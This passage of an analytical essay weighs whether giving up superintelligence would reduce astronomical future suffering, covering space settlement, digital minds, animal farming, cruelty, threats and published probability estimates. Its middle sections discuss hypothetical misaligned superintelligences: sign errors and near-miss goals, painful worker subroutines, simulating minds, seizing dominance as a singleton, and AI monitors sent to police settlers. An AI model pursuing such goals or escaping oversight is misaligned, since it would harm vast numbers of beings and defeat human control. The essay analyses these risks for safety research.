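As in Thorstad's formula, small risks add up over time, but here they also add up across star systems. If a billion systems each have an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of starting such a disaster each year, the chance that at least one does is 63% within a thousand years and over 99.99% within ten thousand.

The arithmetic is correct, but each system's chance could be zero. JordanStone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being physically possible, and even if it is, people might never be able to trigger it. Self-replicating machines are certainly possible, but an advanced civilisation could probably watch for them and destroy them before there were too many. JordanStone also lists superintelligence, and gives an 80% chance that a hostile one could end a galactic civilisation. Relinquishment would remove that threat only if it held in every settlement.

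The chances also needn't be independent. People could send AI monitors with every ship to stop settlers from building anything that could destroy the galaxy. Interstellar travel is slow and difficult, so there would probably be time to design the monitors. Without superintelligence, they might still manage specific tasks, such as preventing the construction of huge particle accelerators, but monitors no cleverer than the settlers might eventually miss something. JordanStone wants much more, including a governance system that accounts for every route to a galactic disaster and that nobody can evade, and suspects this requires a superintelligence.

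JordanStone would ban interstellar travel until people solve these problems. *The Case Against The Stars*, a book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, reaches a similar conclusion from concern about suffering. It argues that if a step is irreversible and could be catastrophic, people should not take it when they can't reliably prevent the catastrophe and could wait without losing comparable benefits. The book treats settlement within the Solar System as easier to govern. The case for waiting is weaker if people permanently give up superintelligence, because the wait would never end if only a superintelligence could provide reliable safeguards.

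By killing everyone, these disasters would also end the suffering, which is awkward for anyone who cares only about the amount of suffering. Suppose people fill the galaxy and a disaster kills them all after a million years instead of five billion. There would then be only a 5,000th as much suffering in total. But if one person in a thousand suffered, that million years would still contain about four billion times as much suffering as all past vertebrate life, on the same rough comparison. So a high risk of disaster lowers the baseline but doesn't remove the s-risk.

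JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for causing such a disaster would be to end astronomical suffering, and suggests that the governance system might include a way to allow one if it failed to prevent that suffering. This would be extremely dangerous, because whoever controlled it could kill everybody, including the great majority who might want to live, and could be mistaken about how bad their lives were. It would be much better to prevent the suffering, which nearly every moral view supports, while very few could accept killing a galaxy.

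### Sadism, revenge and punishment

Torture today is limited because victims die, go numb or escape, and guards may reveal it. Life extension could keep victims alive, as Sotala and Gloor fear, and brain emulation would let a captor copy a victim thousands of times and restore each copy to an earlier state whenever it became numb. With a fixed amount of computing power, running the copies faster would not increase total suffering, because each copy would use proportionally more of that power.

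A malevolent leader could do this on the largest scale, but an ordinary sadist might be able to do it privately. At 20 watts per mind, a gigawatt would run the minds of 50 million victims. This would be an unprecedented horror, but over a thousand years it would amount to only 5 × 10¹⁰ years of suffering. Even if each year were a million times as bad as a fish's, the total would be a ten-millionth of all past vertebrate life. Private cruelty becomes an s-risk only if cruel people control resources in space or are extremely numerous.

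Torres writes that with so many future beings, "someone somewhere would run" simulations full of agony. Ćirković complains that this leaves out the good lives other simulations might contain. His complaint matters for whether the future is good on balance, but not for how much suffering it contains. A bigger problem is that Torres's claim establishes only that there would be some victims, not what share of the galaxy's resources would go towards hurting them.

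Torres's first step may make sadism less likely. People who doubt that another species is conscious may treat its members carelessly, but a sadist wants victims who feel pain. The same goes for revenge, which seems most likely between groups that know each other well and have fought before. If one side in a war between such groups stole an emulation of an enemy, it could take revenge on any number of copies.

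Punishment could have more public support than private sadism. In 2013 the philosopher Rebecca Roache, discussing how technology might lengthen prison sentences, pointed out that an emulated criminal running a million times faster than normal could serve a thousand years in under nine hours. Ćirković notes that people on internet forums have discussed inflicting "eternal punishment" without any thought of space travel. The historical trend is encouraging. Torture was a legal punishment in much of Europe three centuries ago, and almost no government openly defends it now. But a settlement with harsher values could reverse that trend, and one law imposing endless sentences could do more harm than many private sadists.

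None of this requires superintelligence. Long punishment of human prisoners requires only life extension, but each prisoner would still need food, space and guards, which limits how many could be held. Cruelty on an astronomical scale would almost certainly require digital minds that can feel and take few resources to run.

### Threats

Some people might cause suffering to get something else. A settlement could threaten to torture a billion digital minds unless a more compassionate neighbour handed over territory. Even if the neighbour thinks there is only a 1% chance that the threat is serious, it has a reason to give in if it considers the torture more than a hundred times as bad as losing the territory. Because digital minds are easy to copy, the threatener can strengthen the threat by adding victims until the neighbour finds even a small chance of torture intolerable.

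A threat of torture leads to torture only if it fails. The threatener might misjudge what the neighbour cares about, or the neighbour might wrongly assume the threat is a bluff. Long distances make both mistakes more likely. If the settlements are 20 light years apart, a question and its answer take 40 years, and circumstances may have changed completely by then.

Carrying out a threat after it has failed gains the threatener nothing except a reputation for following through. To be believed, the threatener might therefore hand control of the punishment to a machine that nobody can stop. The machine could be quite simple, so this does not require superintelligence either.

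Compassionate settlements could announce that they will never give in to threats. Anyone who believes them has nothing to gain by making one. If somebody makes a threat anyway, the settlement will refuse, and the victims may suffer as a result. Uncertainty about digital minds also offers some protection, since a neighbour who doubts that the threatened programs can feel has less reason to give in.

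Cruelty would probably affect far fewer minds than indifference, because it takes resources and most people dislike it, but the suffering could be much more intense. If one mind in a hundred suffered as a by-product of somebody's work, and one in a million suffered a thousand times as much from deliberate cruelty, cruelty would add 10% to the suffering. If a cruel government controlled one mind in a hundred and tortured all of them this intensely, it would cause a thousand times as much suffering as indifference.

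## What a superintelligence might cause and what it might prevent

A sufficiently powerful agent could stop wars between settlements and free the victims of private torturers. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence the most likely agent to do this, but they think it could also cause astronomical suffering. It might mistreat its workers, run simulations full of misery or bungle an attempt at utopia if its goals were bad. A superintelligence with good goals could prevent suffering that comes from human competition and cruelty, such as an economy of overworked emulations or torture as entertainment. Relinquishing superintelligence would avoid the suffering it might cause, but would also give up its help in preventing other suffering.

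### The harm a superintelligence could do

A superintelligence would need workers, including robots and programs that handle parts of larger tasks. If pain were an efficient way to guide them, a superintelligence that gave no weight to suffering would have a reason to build workers that feel pain. Sotala and Gloor call such workers *suffering subroutines*. People feel empathy partly because it helped their ancestors cooperate, but a superintelligence without rivals would not need anyone's cooperation.

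A superintelligence's workers might feel pain without any pleasure to make up for it. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions trigger specific reactions, such as fleeing in fear, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships over time. A superintelligence that met all its workers' needs and did not want them to become independent might have a use for fear but not for joy. This is a guess based on a theory about people, and workers without any feelings might require fewer resources.

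Simulations are another possible source of suffering. A superintelligence that wanted to predict human behaviour might simulate people in enough detail that they could feel, test them in different situations and then delete them. Bostrom calls this *mind crime*. A superintelligence might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent life arises, and so whether to expect rivals in space. A thousand complete reruns, if detailed enough for the animals to feel, would contain a thousand times as much suffering as there has been on Earth. The superintelligence would probably look for shortcuts, but only to save computing power.

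The most obvious reason a superintelligence might cause astronomical suffering is indifference. But it could also care deeply about humans and ignore every other kind of mind, or value all happiness equally but settle space too hastily. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this literally might send out robots that suffer instead of waiting until it had designed ones that don't. Its makers could also tell it to give everyone alive a galaxy to use as they liked. If one person in a million were a sadist, sadists would then own about 8,000 galaxies.

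A superintelligence with almost the right goals could be worse than one with goals unrelated to human values. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these might do terrible harm by enforcing them. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering describes two simpler cases of a *near miss*. In one, programmers describe human values perfectly, but a sign error makes the AI minimise what they meant it to maximise. In the other, they ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI gets happiness slightly wrong and fills the universe with minds that have depression or schizophrenia.

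People sometimes make errors of the first kind. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The mistake helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

The same essay estimates how unlikely such an error must be for teaching an AI to care about suffering to be worthwhile. Suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Teaching an AI to care about suffering can prevent at most that millionth, whereas a sign error could cause all the suffering that is physically possible. If the chance of a sign error is above one in a million, teaching the AI to care does more harm than good in expectation. The essay calls this calculation simplistic. Developers could catch a crude sign error with routine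 checks, but they might miss subtler errors with similar effects.

Nobody knows whether near misses are worse on average than complete failures. An AI that had learned most of what people value might at least avoid simulating animals being eaten alive. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor expects most near misses to cause about as much suffering as an AI with random goals, and a few to cause far more. Research on AI safety could therefore raise the risk of astronomical suffering before lowering it, because near misses are most likely when research is good enough to bring an AI's goals close to human values but not good enough to make them match.

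Safety researchers could concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes. The Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that this is easier than achieving one very specific good outcome. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety test. They also discuss AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that a sign error could not make it pursue the worst outcomes instead. Such an AI would be safer but less able to govern a civilisation well, so it might not prevent much suffering.

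### What the cure would require

To prevent most human-caused suffering, a superintelligence would have to be controlled (pursuing the goals its makers intended), compassionate (with goals that cover everyone who can suffer) and dominant (strong enough to stop anyone else from causing suffering). Bostrom calls the dominant position a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, whether an AI, a government or something else. If each condition had an independent, even chance of being met, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

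Meeting two of the conditions could be worse than meeting none. Suppose a superintelligence is dominant and does exactly what its makers want, but they see nothing wrong with fish farms. It could then build fish farms across the Solar System and keep them running for as long as the Sun shines. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) warns of this sort of outcome, arguing that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent.

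A compassionate superintelligence that was not dominant would be vulnerable to threats of torture, as a compassionate settlement would be. Such threats would not work on an indifferent AI. Gloor also suspects that competition between several AIs is especially likely to produce minds that can feel, because each AI would have to constantly model the others and react under time pressure.

Even a superintelligence that met all three conditions might not stay compassionate. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik finds it unclear whether an advanced civilisation could stop its goals from drifting. His *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* mentions Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that an AI expecting alien competitors might rush to build more powerful successors without being able to check their goals.

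An AI that gave suffering only a little weight might still prevent a great deal of it, if doing so sacrificed little efficiency. Gloor imagines a compassionate AI that still runs some simulations, but fewer and less detailed ones, and that accepts slightly less efficient robots if they are happier. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, likewise think that the owners of digital workers could avoid most of the suffering while keeping most of the productivity.

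Gloor thinks a nearly ideal future is about 40 times less likely than all the futures combined in which people or their successors settle space with much worse results. But many of the futures he counts as failures could still contain far less suffering than a future without any superintelligence.

### Could people do the work themselves?

Sotala and Gloor recognise that a world government could also be a singleton, as could a civilisation whose members all came to share the same values, but they doubt that either will happen soon. That is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to become a singleton first. If people forgo superintelligence, however, a world government could take a thousand years to form and still precede most space settlement.

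The government would have to be good, though, and stay good. Human-level AI might help, since the methods that Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes for preserving a regime would work for a wide variety of values. A constitution that forbade cruelty to any mind could last as long as a tyranny. But its drafters would have to know in advance which minds can suffer, or let later generations correct their mistakes, and those generations could also make things worse. A government powerful enough to prevent cruelty everywhere could also become a tyranny.

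Treaties are less dangerous because they can leave most of life unregulated. Settlements could agree to ban a few practices, such as factory farms, endless prison sentences and the use of digital workers who are in pain. But everyone might want such a ban and still not get it. In an example Sotala and Gloor borrow from the blogger Scott Alexander, nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its army and spent the savings on infrastructure, but no country has a reason to go first.

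Countries sometimes solve this problem. Nearly all have joined the treaty against chemical weapons, which provides for inspections. The treaty has not worked perfectly. Syria joined in 2013 and, according to international investigators, dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Similar inspections might work reasonably well within the Solar System. Settlements around other stars would need AI monitors on every ship, and a superintelligence would be harder to fool than a human-level monitor.

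Moral change could make enforcement less necessary. DiGiovanni lists norms against risking large-scale suffering among the broad ways to reduce s-risks, along with more stable political institutions. But 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* points out that almost every past society committed atrocities that it failed to recognise as such, and infers that future societies will do the same by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful, because they think far more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer, and laws already reflect this by banning many kinds of harm.

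The hope of a cure also depends on moral change, because a superintelligence under human control will care about fish or digital workers only if the people who control it do, or if they let it improve on their values. People who cared that much would probably sign treaties too. A superintelligence would add better enforcement, more lasting rules and faster invention. Invention might matter most. For example, the philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that learn from differences between degrees of pleasure and never need to feel pain. If researchers could build such minds cheaply, even owners who cared very little might use them, and AI below superintelligence could help with the research.

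People could prevent or relieve some astronomical suffering without superintelligence, mostly where it comes from a few recognisable practices and the settlements are close together. They would have much more trouble with suffering that is spread over many stars or that takes great knowledge to relieve.

### Suffering that nobody relieves

Some suffering might exist whatever people do in space. If animals on distant planets go hungry and get eaten, nobody on Earth caused it, but a capable civilisation might be able to help them. If it failed to, their continued suffering would be suffering *by omission*. Relinquishing superintelligence could make this failure more likely by removing the most capable source of help.

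Gloor considers s-risks by omission unlikely because the universe appears to be empty. He adds that preventing them would require compassionate values to control the future robustly, which he also thinks is unlikely. In a note, he mentions one possible exception: a superintelligence with good values might bargain with AIs elsewhere in the universe to reduce suffering there.

The lack of any visible sign of aliens is better evidence against alien civilisations than against alien animals. A civilisation that used most of the light of many stars should be visible from far away, but no telescope could detect fish on a planet a thousand light years away. As with terraforming, an s-risk would need animals on only about one in 600,000 of the galaxy's habitable planets. Life may be rarer than that, or rarely get beyond microbes, but astronomers can't yet rule out animals being that common.

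A broader reason to take omission seriously, according to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, is that people keep discovering new things to care about. Concern for wild animals is recent, as is concern for people who will live millions of years from now. With more knowledge, people might conclude that the universe is already full of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention the possibility that even basic physical processes have some kind of experience, though they expect any important discovery to be something nobody has thought of yet.

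They illustrate what this could mean with some self-described wild guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains a great deal that people would want to relieve.
- If it does, future people will use a quarter of their altruistic resources to relieve it.
- They will use 40 times as much on altruistic projects as on malicious ones.

On average, about 5% of these resources would relieve suffering and 2.5% would create it, so people would relieve twice as much suffering as they created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, because there might not be enough suffering to use up the resources. A more serious problem is that the calculation includes only malicious harm, so it leaves out new fish farms and overworked emulations. If the by-products of ordinary business caused as much suffering as malice did, the advantage would disappear.

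Tomasik argues that settling space would cause more suffering as a by-product than settlers could prevent by rescue, because planets catch so little of their stars' light. Settlers who captured 1% of the Sun's light would have about 20 million times as much energy as reaches Earth. So even if every star had a planet like Earth and settlers ended all the suffering there, they would increase the total if their activities caused more than one 20-millionth as much suffering per watt as nature does. Human settlers almost certainly would not meet such a strict standard. A careful superintelligence might, or it might send small rescue missions without settling the stars.

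Giving up superintelligence could therefore mean losing a rescuer, but that depends on whether there are many victims elsewhere, whether anyone would want to help them, and whether the helpers would cause less suffering than they relieved. Even the second condition is doubtful, since Tomasik expects environmentalists to want alien habitats left alone.

### Alien settlers

If humans decide not to settle the galaxy in order to avoid causing suffering, aliens might settle it instead and cause more. This matters for relinquishment because a government that enforced it might also forbid interstellar travel.

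Tomasik compares the two possibilities with a simple model. Settlement by aliens causes 1 unit of suffering, and settlement by humans who keep their values causes only 0.5, because he guesses that humans are more compassionate than the average civilisation. But humans may lose control of their own expansion, either to an AI with arbitrary goals or to competition that gradually replaces their values. He assumes that these uncompassionate forces would cause 1 unit, as aliens would. If the chance that they take over is *Q*, the suffering to expect from human expansion is

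*Q* × 1 + (1 − *Q*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5*Q*.

If humans stay home and aliens come with probability *P*, the expected suffering is *P*. Human expansion is therefore better only if *P* is greater than 0.5 + 0.5*Q*. Tomasik uses *Q* = 0.5, which he suspects is too low, and gets a threshold of 0.75. With *Q* = 0.2, the threshold would be 0.6.

He doubts that anyone can justify a probability above 75% that aliens would settle this part of the universe. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a best guess that other civilisations would take 84% of the resources humans leave, and a cautious estimate of 64%. Used as values of *P*, these would favour human expansion if *Q* were below 0.68 or 0.28 respectively. But both figures assume that people making a choice should also count the matching choices of their exact copies elsewhere in a very large universe, which gives extra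 weight to universes with more civilisations. Someone who counts only the direct effects of a choice would conclude that other civilisations would probably leave most of the resources unused, and staying home would look better.

The assumption that humans would cause half as much suffering as aliens is also a guess. Tomasik concedes that humans might cause more, since the minds they create would resemble their own and so might be more likely to suffer in ways people recognise.

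Relinquishment lowers *Q* by removing the risk that a superintelligence takes over, but not to zero, because competition could still distort people's values. Suppose a superintelligence has a 37.5% chance of taking over and, if it doesn't, competition has a 20% chance of distorting people's values. *Q* is then 0.5, and relinquishment reduces it to 0.2. The expected suffering from human expansion falls by a fifth, from 0.75 to 0.6.

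Competition might do less damage than this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that selection favours patience rather than selfishness, since altruists who plan far ahead will also gather power to use later. Tomasik accepts that altruism might survive, but notes that humane values have only mild control over the world today and sees little reason to expect much more in the distant future. Giving up superintelligence could also make competition worse by removing the most likely means of stopping it.

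Two changes to the model show how much its result depends on what the superintelligence does. In the original, the best possible outcome is 0.5 units of suffering. If a superintelligence that did not go wrong would reduce suffering to 0.1 units, the expected total with superintelligence would be about 0.44, lower than the 0.6 without it. But if one that did go wrong caused ten times as much suffering as alien settlers, the expected total with superintelligence would be about 3.8, and relinquishment would avoid more than four-fifths of it.

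## Comparing the suffering avoided with the suffering that remains

The reasoning behind Tomasik's model of alien settlers also applies to farms, tyrannies and every other source of suffering, and a short formula can express it.

### The gain from relinquishment

Let *A* be the expected suffering that a superintelligence would itself cause, for instance by building workers that feel pain. Every other source of suffering, such as animal farming in space, gets a number *i* and three quantities:

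- *mᵢ*, its size, is the average amount of suffering it causes if it happens.
- *pᵢ* is the chance that it happens if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.
- *qᵢ* is the chance that it happens if somebody does.

If nobody builds a superintelligence, the expected suffering is the baseline, Σ *pᵢmᵢ*, where Σ means adding up all the sources. If somebody does, it is *A* + Σ *qᵢmᵢ*. The gain from relinquishment is the difference:

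gain = *A* − Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)*mᵢ*.

The sum is the suffering from other sources that a superintelligence would have prevented. If a superintelligence would instead make those sources more likely, the sum is negative, and subtracting it increases the gain.

A superintelligence could make farms in space less likely by persuading people to give them up or by killing everyone who might build them. Both count as improvements under the formula because it measures only amounts of suffering. A low *qᵢ* is therefore not enough to make a superintelligence desirable.

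Multiplying the chance of a loss by its average size is standard in risk analysis, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does the same. The average has to include rare, enormous cases. Suppose a source of suffering, when it occurs, causes 10 units 99% of the time and 9,010 units the other 1%. The average is 100 units, ten times the typical case. Gloor tentatively suggests in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that suffering risks follow this kind of pattern, as wars do, with a few conflicts accounting for most violent deaths. If so, we can infer little about the average from decades without a third world war.

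The formula is simplified in that it treats each source of suffering as equally large in both futures and assumes that somebody will build a superintelligence unless people give it up. The second simplification is easy to correct. If there is only an 80% chance that somebody would have built one, relinquishment achieves roughly 80% of the gain.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a superintelligence causes 1,000 units of suffering, so *A* is 20. One other source would cause 100 units, and its chance is 5% without superintelligence and 3% with it. Relinquishment avoids the 20 expected units but gives up the (5% − 3%) × 100 = 2 units that superintelligence would have prevented. Expected suffering therefore falls by 20 − 2 = 18 units, from 23 to 5.

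If the chance is 0.1% instead of 2%, *A* is 1 and the gain is 1 − 2 = −1, so relinquishment raises the expected suffering from 4 units to 5. Relinquishment leaves 5 units at either chance, because they don't depend on how dangerous a superintelligence would be. The two options are equally good when the chance is 0.2%.

A superintelligence might also make the other source more likely, or change its size. If its size is *Mᵢ* with superintelligence, the formula becomes

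gain = *A* − Σ (*pᵢmᵢ* − *qᵢMᵢ*).

| Other source if somebody builds a superintelligence | Gain if *A* = 20 | Gain if *A* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% chance, 100 units | 18 | −1 |
| 5% chance, 100 units | 20 | 1 |
| 8% chance, 100 units | 23 | 4 |
| 3% chance, 1,000 units | 45 | 26 |
| 3% chance, 10 units | 15.3 | −3.7 |

The fourth row could describe a superintelligence that does nothing cruel itself but helps people spread their farms to many more places. The farms become less likely, perhaps because some of its makers object to them, but ten times as large. Giving up even this fairly harmless superintelligence would avoid a lot of suffering.

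Size can change the result much more than probability can. A 5% chance can rise at most twentyfold, whereas settling the whole Milky Way instead of just the Solar System multiplies the available starlight by about 100 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on whether people without superintelligence would eventually reach other stars. If they arrived only thousands of years later, *m* and *M* could be almost equal. If they never left the Solar System, *M* could be vastly larger than *m*, and the formula with a fixed size would greatly understate the gain.

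### Why suffering on Earth barely registers

Nearly all the suffering people know about happens on Earth, but it makes almost no difference to the total on an astronomical scale. Gloor illustrates this by comparing two futures of equal length. In "business as usual", Earth remains the only place with suffering, and life there continues as it does today, with poverty, mental illness, factory farms and wild animals that die young. In "astronomical suffering", settlers spread through space and create an enormous population with little or no happiness. Nine-tenths of its members suffer moderately, and the rest suffer strongly or unbearably.

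Gloor points out that if each future has a 10% chance, turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than reducing the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point.

The difference depends on the size of the settlement. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. If suffering scaled with energy use, a civilisation that used all of the Sun's output would produce as much suffering in about five and a half months as Earth would in a billion years. Lowering the chance of such a civilisation from 10% to 9% would prevent about 220 million times as much suffering as the paradise would. Even if its inhabitants suffered only a thousandth as much per watt as life on Earth does, the reduction would still prevent 220,000 times as much.

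The two 10% figures are assumptions, not estimates. Gloor thinks outcomes as bad as his astronomical one are very rare, and he doubts that people would stay as they are now for very long. But the conclusion hardly depends on these chances. If suffering is proportional to energy, even a one-in-a-billion chance of the larger future would mean more expected suffering than a 10% chance of business as usual.

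Some people would rather ignore chances that small. Treating extremely small probabilities as zero is one way to avoid *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises an infinite reward tomorrow, and expected value seems to favour paying however unlikely the promise is. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that this doesn't justify ignoring s-risks, because they could come about in many ways, most of which involve familiar causes such as indifference, cruelty and badly designed incentives. This is a good reason to think the chance is far above one in a billion, though it doesn't establish how far above.

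The formula can therefore omit anything confined to Earth, even a lasting tyranny, unless it affects what happens in space.

### Ranking the sources

The table ranks the other sources by how large they could become within the Solar System. A size of 1 means as many years of suffering as in all past vertebrate life on Earth. The assumptions are illustrative, and the sizes do not account for the chance that a source never occurs. As before, a year of suffering counts the same as a year of a wild fish's life, except that a year of torture counts a thousand times as much.

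| Source | Assumption | Size | Effect of banning only superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | One in a thousand suffers, for 5 billion years | 2 million | Small; there might even be more copies |
| Deliberate cruelty | Torturers hold one digital mind in a million, for 5 billion years | 2 million | Small |
| Animal farming | People fill the Solar System and farm a tenth as many vertebrates per person as today | 320,000 | None, or an increase |
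| Totalitarian rule | Everyone in the Solar System suffers, for a million years | 40 | Permanent rule becomes harder, but enforcement might help a tyrant |
| Wild animals | Mars has seas as full of life as Earth's, for a billion years | 2 | None |
| War | Everyone in the Solar System suffers for a month and dies | A 300,000th | None |

All six risks depend on people or machines settling space, and the first two also depend on computers being able to feel. Digital minds would therefore rank lower for someone who doubts that computers can feel. If digital minds and people who farm animals were equally likely to settle space, farming would rank first for anyone who put the chance of digital feeling below 16%. Cruelty ties for first only because of the numbers chosen for the table, since indifference would probably affect far more minds.

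Totalitarian rule matters most for its effect on the other sources of suffering, for instance by protecting farms from criticism. If its subjects were digital instead of human, the same regime would have a size of 400,000.

Wild animal suffering could exceed the amount in the table only if settlers reach other stars, and even then suffering on farms and among digital minds could grow much more.

A ban on superintelligence does little to restrain any of the three largest sources of suffering. A cap on total computing power would restrain digital minds and the people who might torture them, but restraining farms would require a separate law.

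### What the sources have in common

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that the sources of suffering don't depend on one another. For example, if researchers proved that computers can't feel, animal farms and tyrannies would be as likely as before. Gloor adds that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several possible events will happen.

Both points are right, but the sources of suffering still share an important precondition, which is the ability to create vast numbers of beings. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) calls this ability a basic risk factor. If the number of beings were fixed, their lives could be horrible and very long, but their total misery would be limited. Settling space would remove much of that limit for nearly every source.

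Suppose there are five possible sources of astronomical suffering, each with a 10% chance of occurring. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 41%, and the chance of three or more is under 1%. Suppose instead that all five require settlement, which has a 20% chance, and that if settlement happens, each independently has a 50% chance. Each source still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 19%, and the chance of three or more rises to 10%.

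The expected suffering is the same whether or not the sources are connected, because expected amounts add up either way. The connection makes bad futures rarer but worse. It also means changing how settlement happens could reduce several sources at once, whereas removing one of five independent sources would leave the other four unchanged.

Sources of suffering also compete for resources. Settlers can use sunlight to feed animals or to run computers, but they can't use the same light for both, so adding up the most suffering each source could produce would exaggerate the baseline.

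The shared precondition, settlement, makes it harder for a superintelligence to reduce the total. In the invented example, the superintelligence lowered the chance of suffering from the other source from 5% to 3%. Suppose that the 5% came from a 50% chance of settlement and a 10% chance that settlers would then cause this kind of suffering. If the superintelligence raised the chance of settlement to 90%, it would have to reduce the 10% to about 3.3% to reach the same 3% overall. If it reduced the 10% only to 6.7%, the overall chance would rise to 6%, and expected suffering would rise too, because settlement would be so much more likely.

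### Sources nobody has thought of

Tomasik finds it plausible that something totally unexpected will dominate future suffering, perhaps a discovery in physics, neuroscience or philosophy. The Center for Reducing Suffering compares this with the twentieth century, when industrial technology enabled kinds of suffering that earlier generations could not have imagined, such as the destruction of whole cities by nuclear weapons.

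The formula should also include unknown sources of suffering. Leaving them out assumes that they would contribute equally with and without superintelligence, which is unlikely. A superintelligence would probably discover dangerous technologies sooner, and might discover some that people never would. But people have a very long time to make their own discoveries, and they might be slower to notice that something they had made could suffer.

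One argument for relinquishment is that people who wait can learn more and still change their minds, while a superintelligence might be impossible to undo. Tomasik and Gloor are sceptical of a similar argument, that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Tomasik expects that if people discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Gloor observes that careless people, who most need the ability to reconsider, wouldn't use it, while careful and compassionate people would avoid most bad futures anyway.

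Their objection weakens the case for waiting but doesn't remove it. Waiting still has some value if people have even a modest chance of becoming wiser and remain free to change course. *Permanent* relinquishment would give up part of that freedom.

### Published probability judgements

The table includes published numerical judgements relevant to these questions from Tomasik's *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Stafforini's *My beliefs*, which answers an earlier version of the same list, and Anthis's *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022). It also includes Gloor's estimate, the survey by Caviola and Saad, and a 2026 survey from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

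| Source | Judgement | Answer | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | Settling space causes more suffering than it prevents | 72% | Humans or their successors settle space |
| Stafforini | Settling space increases total suffering | 99% | The same |
| Stafforini | Suffering outweighs happiness | 1% | The same |
| Gloor | A nearly ideal future, compared with all less happy ones | About 40 times less likely | Somebody settles space |
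| Anthis | The value of human expansion is negative | About 70% of the ways of combining the evidence | Humanity survives and expands |
| Tomasik | Human-controlled AGI leads to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI | 52% | Somebody builds AGI |
| Stafforini | The same | 5% | The same |
| Caviola and Saad | Digital minds' lives are bad on balance | 20% of those who answered | Machine learning produces a digital mind by 2040; ten years have passed since the first |
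| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) | Nothing further |

Stafforini's estimate is 1% or 99%, depending on how the statement is worded. The original statement was that settling space "will cause net suffering", which he first took to mean that suffering would outweigh happiness. He thought this very unlikely (1%) because future people will prefer happiness and work towards it. But he considered it virtually certain (99%) that there would be more suffering than before, because there would be so many more minds. Tomasik's 72%, like Stafforini's 99%, is an estimate about suffering alone, whereas Anthis also counts happiness and other good things.

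Tomasik and Stafforini also disagree about how likely a civilisation from Earth is to settle the whole galaxy. Tomasik gives a 50% chance, and Stafforini gives 10%, largely because he thinks humanity may well die out first. Multiplying these by the probability each gives that settlement would increase suffering yields very roughly 36% for Tomasik and 10% for Stafforini. So although Stafforini is more confident that settlement would increase suffering, he should think it less likely that settlement will happen and increase suffering.

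Their disagreement about AGI bears directly on *A*. Stafforini thinks that an uncontrolled AI would probably cause no suffering, while people in control of AI would cause some suffering along with much more happiness. If he is right, giving up superintelligence to keep people in charge could increase suffering. Tomasik expects even an AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, to need workers that might be sentient.

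In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) cites Tomasik's 52% to challenge the assumption that a human-controlled future would obviously be better. He thinks that avoiding the worst human-controlled futures is about as urgent as avoiding the worst AI-controlled ones, and doubts that a pause in AI development is the best way to reduce both risks together. But even if the two kinds of future were equally likely to go badly, the amounts of suffering could be very different, because a superintelligence could probably cause more harm than people could, and also prevent more.

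Sotala and Gloor judge more broadly that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's numbers are the most recent, but they concern much smaller harms. An accident that killed 50 people would count under its question, but we would learn almost nothing from it about suffering in space.

None of these judgements gives a value for *A*, *pᵢ* or *qᵢ*. Even Tomasik's 72% is not specific to a world that has given up superintelligence. It probably covers many futures with superintelligence, because he thinks there is an 80% chance that people will eventually build human-level AGI if nothing else disrupts civilisation. Using his figure for the baseline would require assuming that settlement without superintelligence causes and prevents suffering in the same proportions as settlement in the futures he considered.

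### If the numbers are only guesses

These published estimates are tentative. Tomasik calls most of his "quick intuitive guesses". Gloor's own reasoning suggested that a nearly ideal future was about 100 times less likely than the alternatives, but he changed this to 40 times because other people were more optimistic. Anthis recommends treating all such estimates with great skepticism.

Better forecasting methods may not help much. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* notes that intelligence analysts have developed techniques that predict near-future events well. Forecasters can improve at this because they soon find out whether they were right, but they won't get that feedback on a forecast about farms in the year one million.

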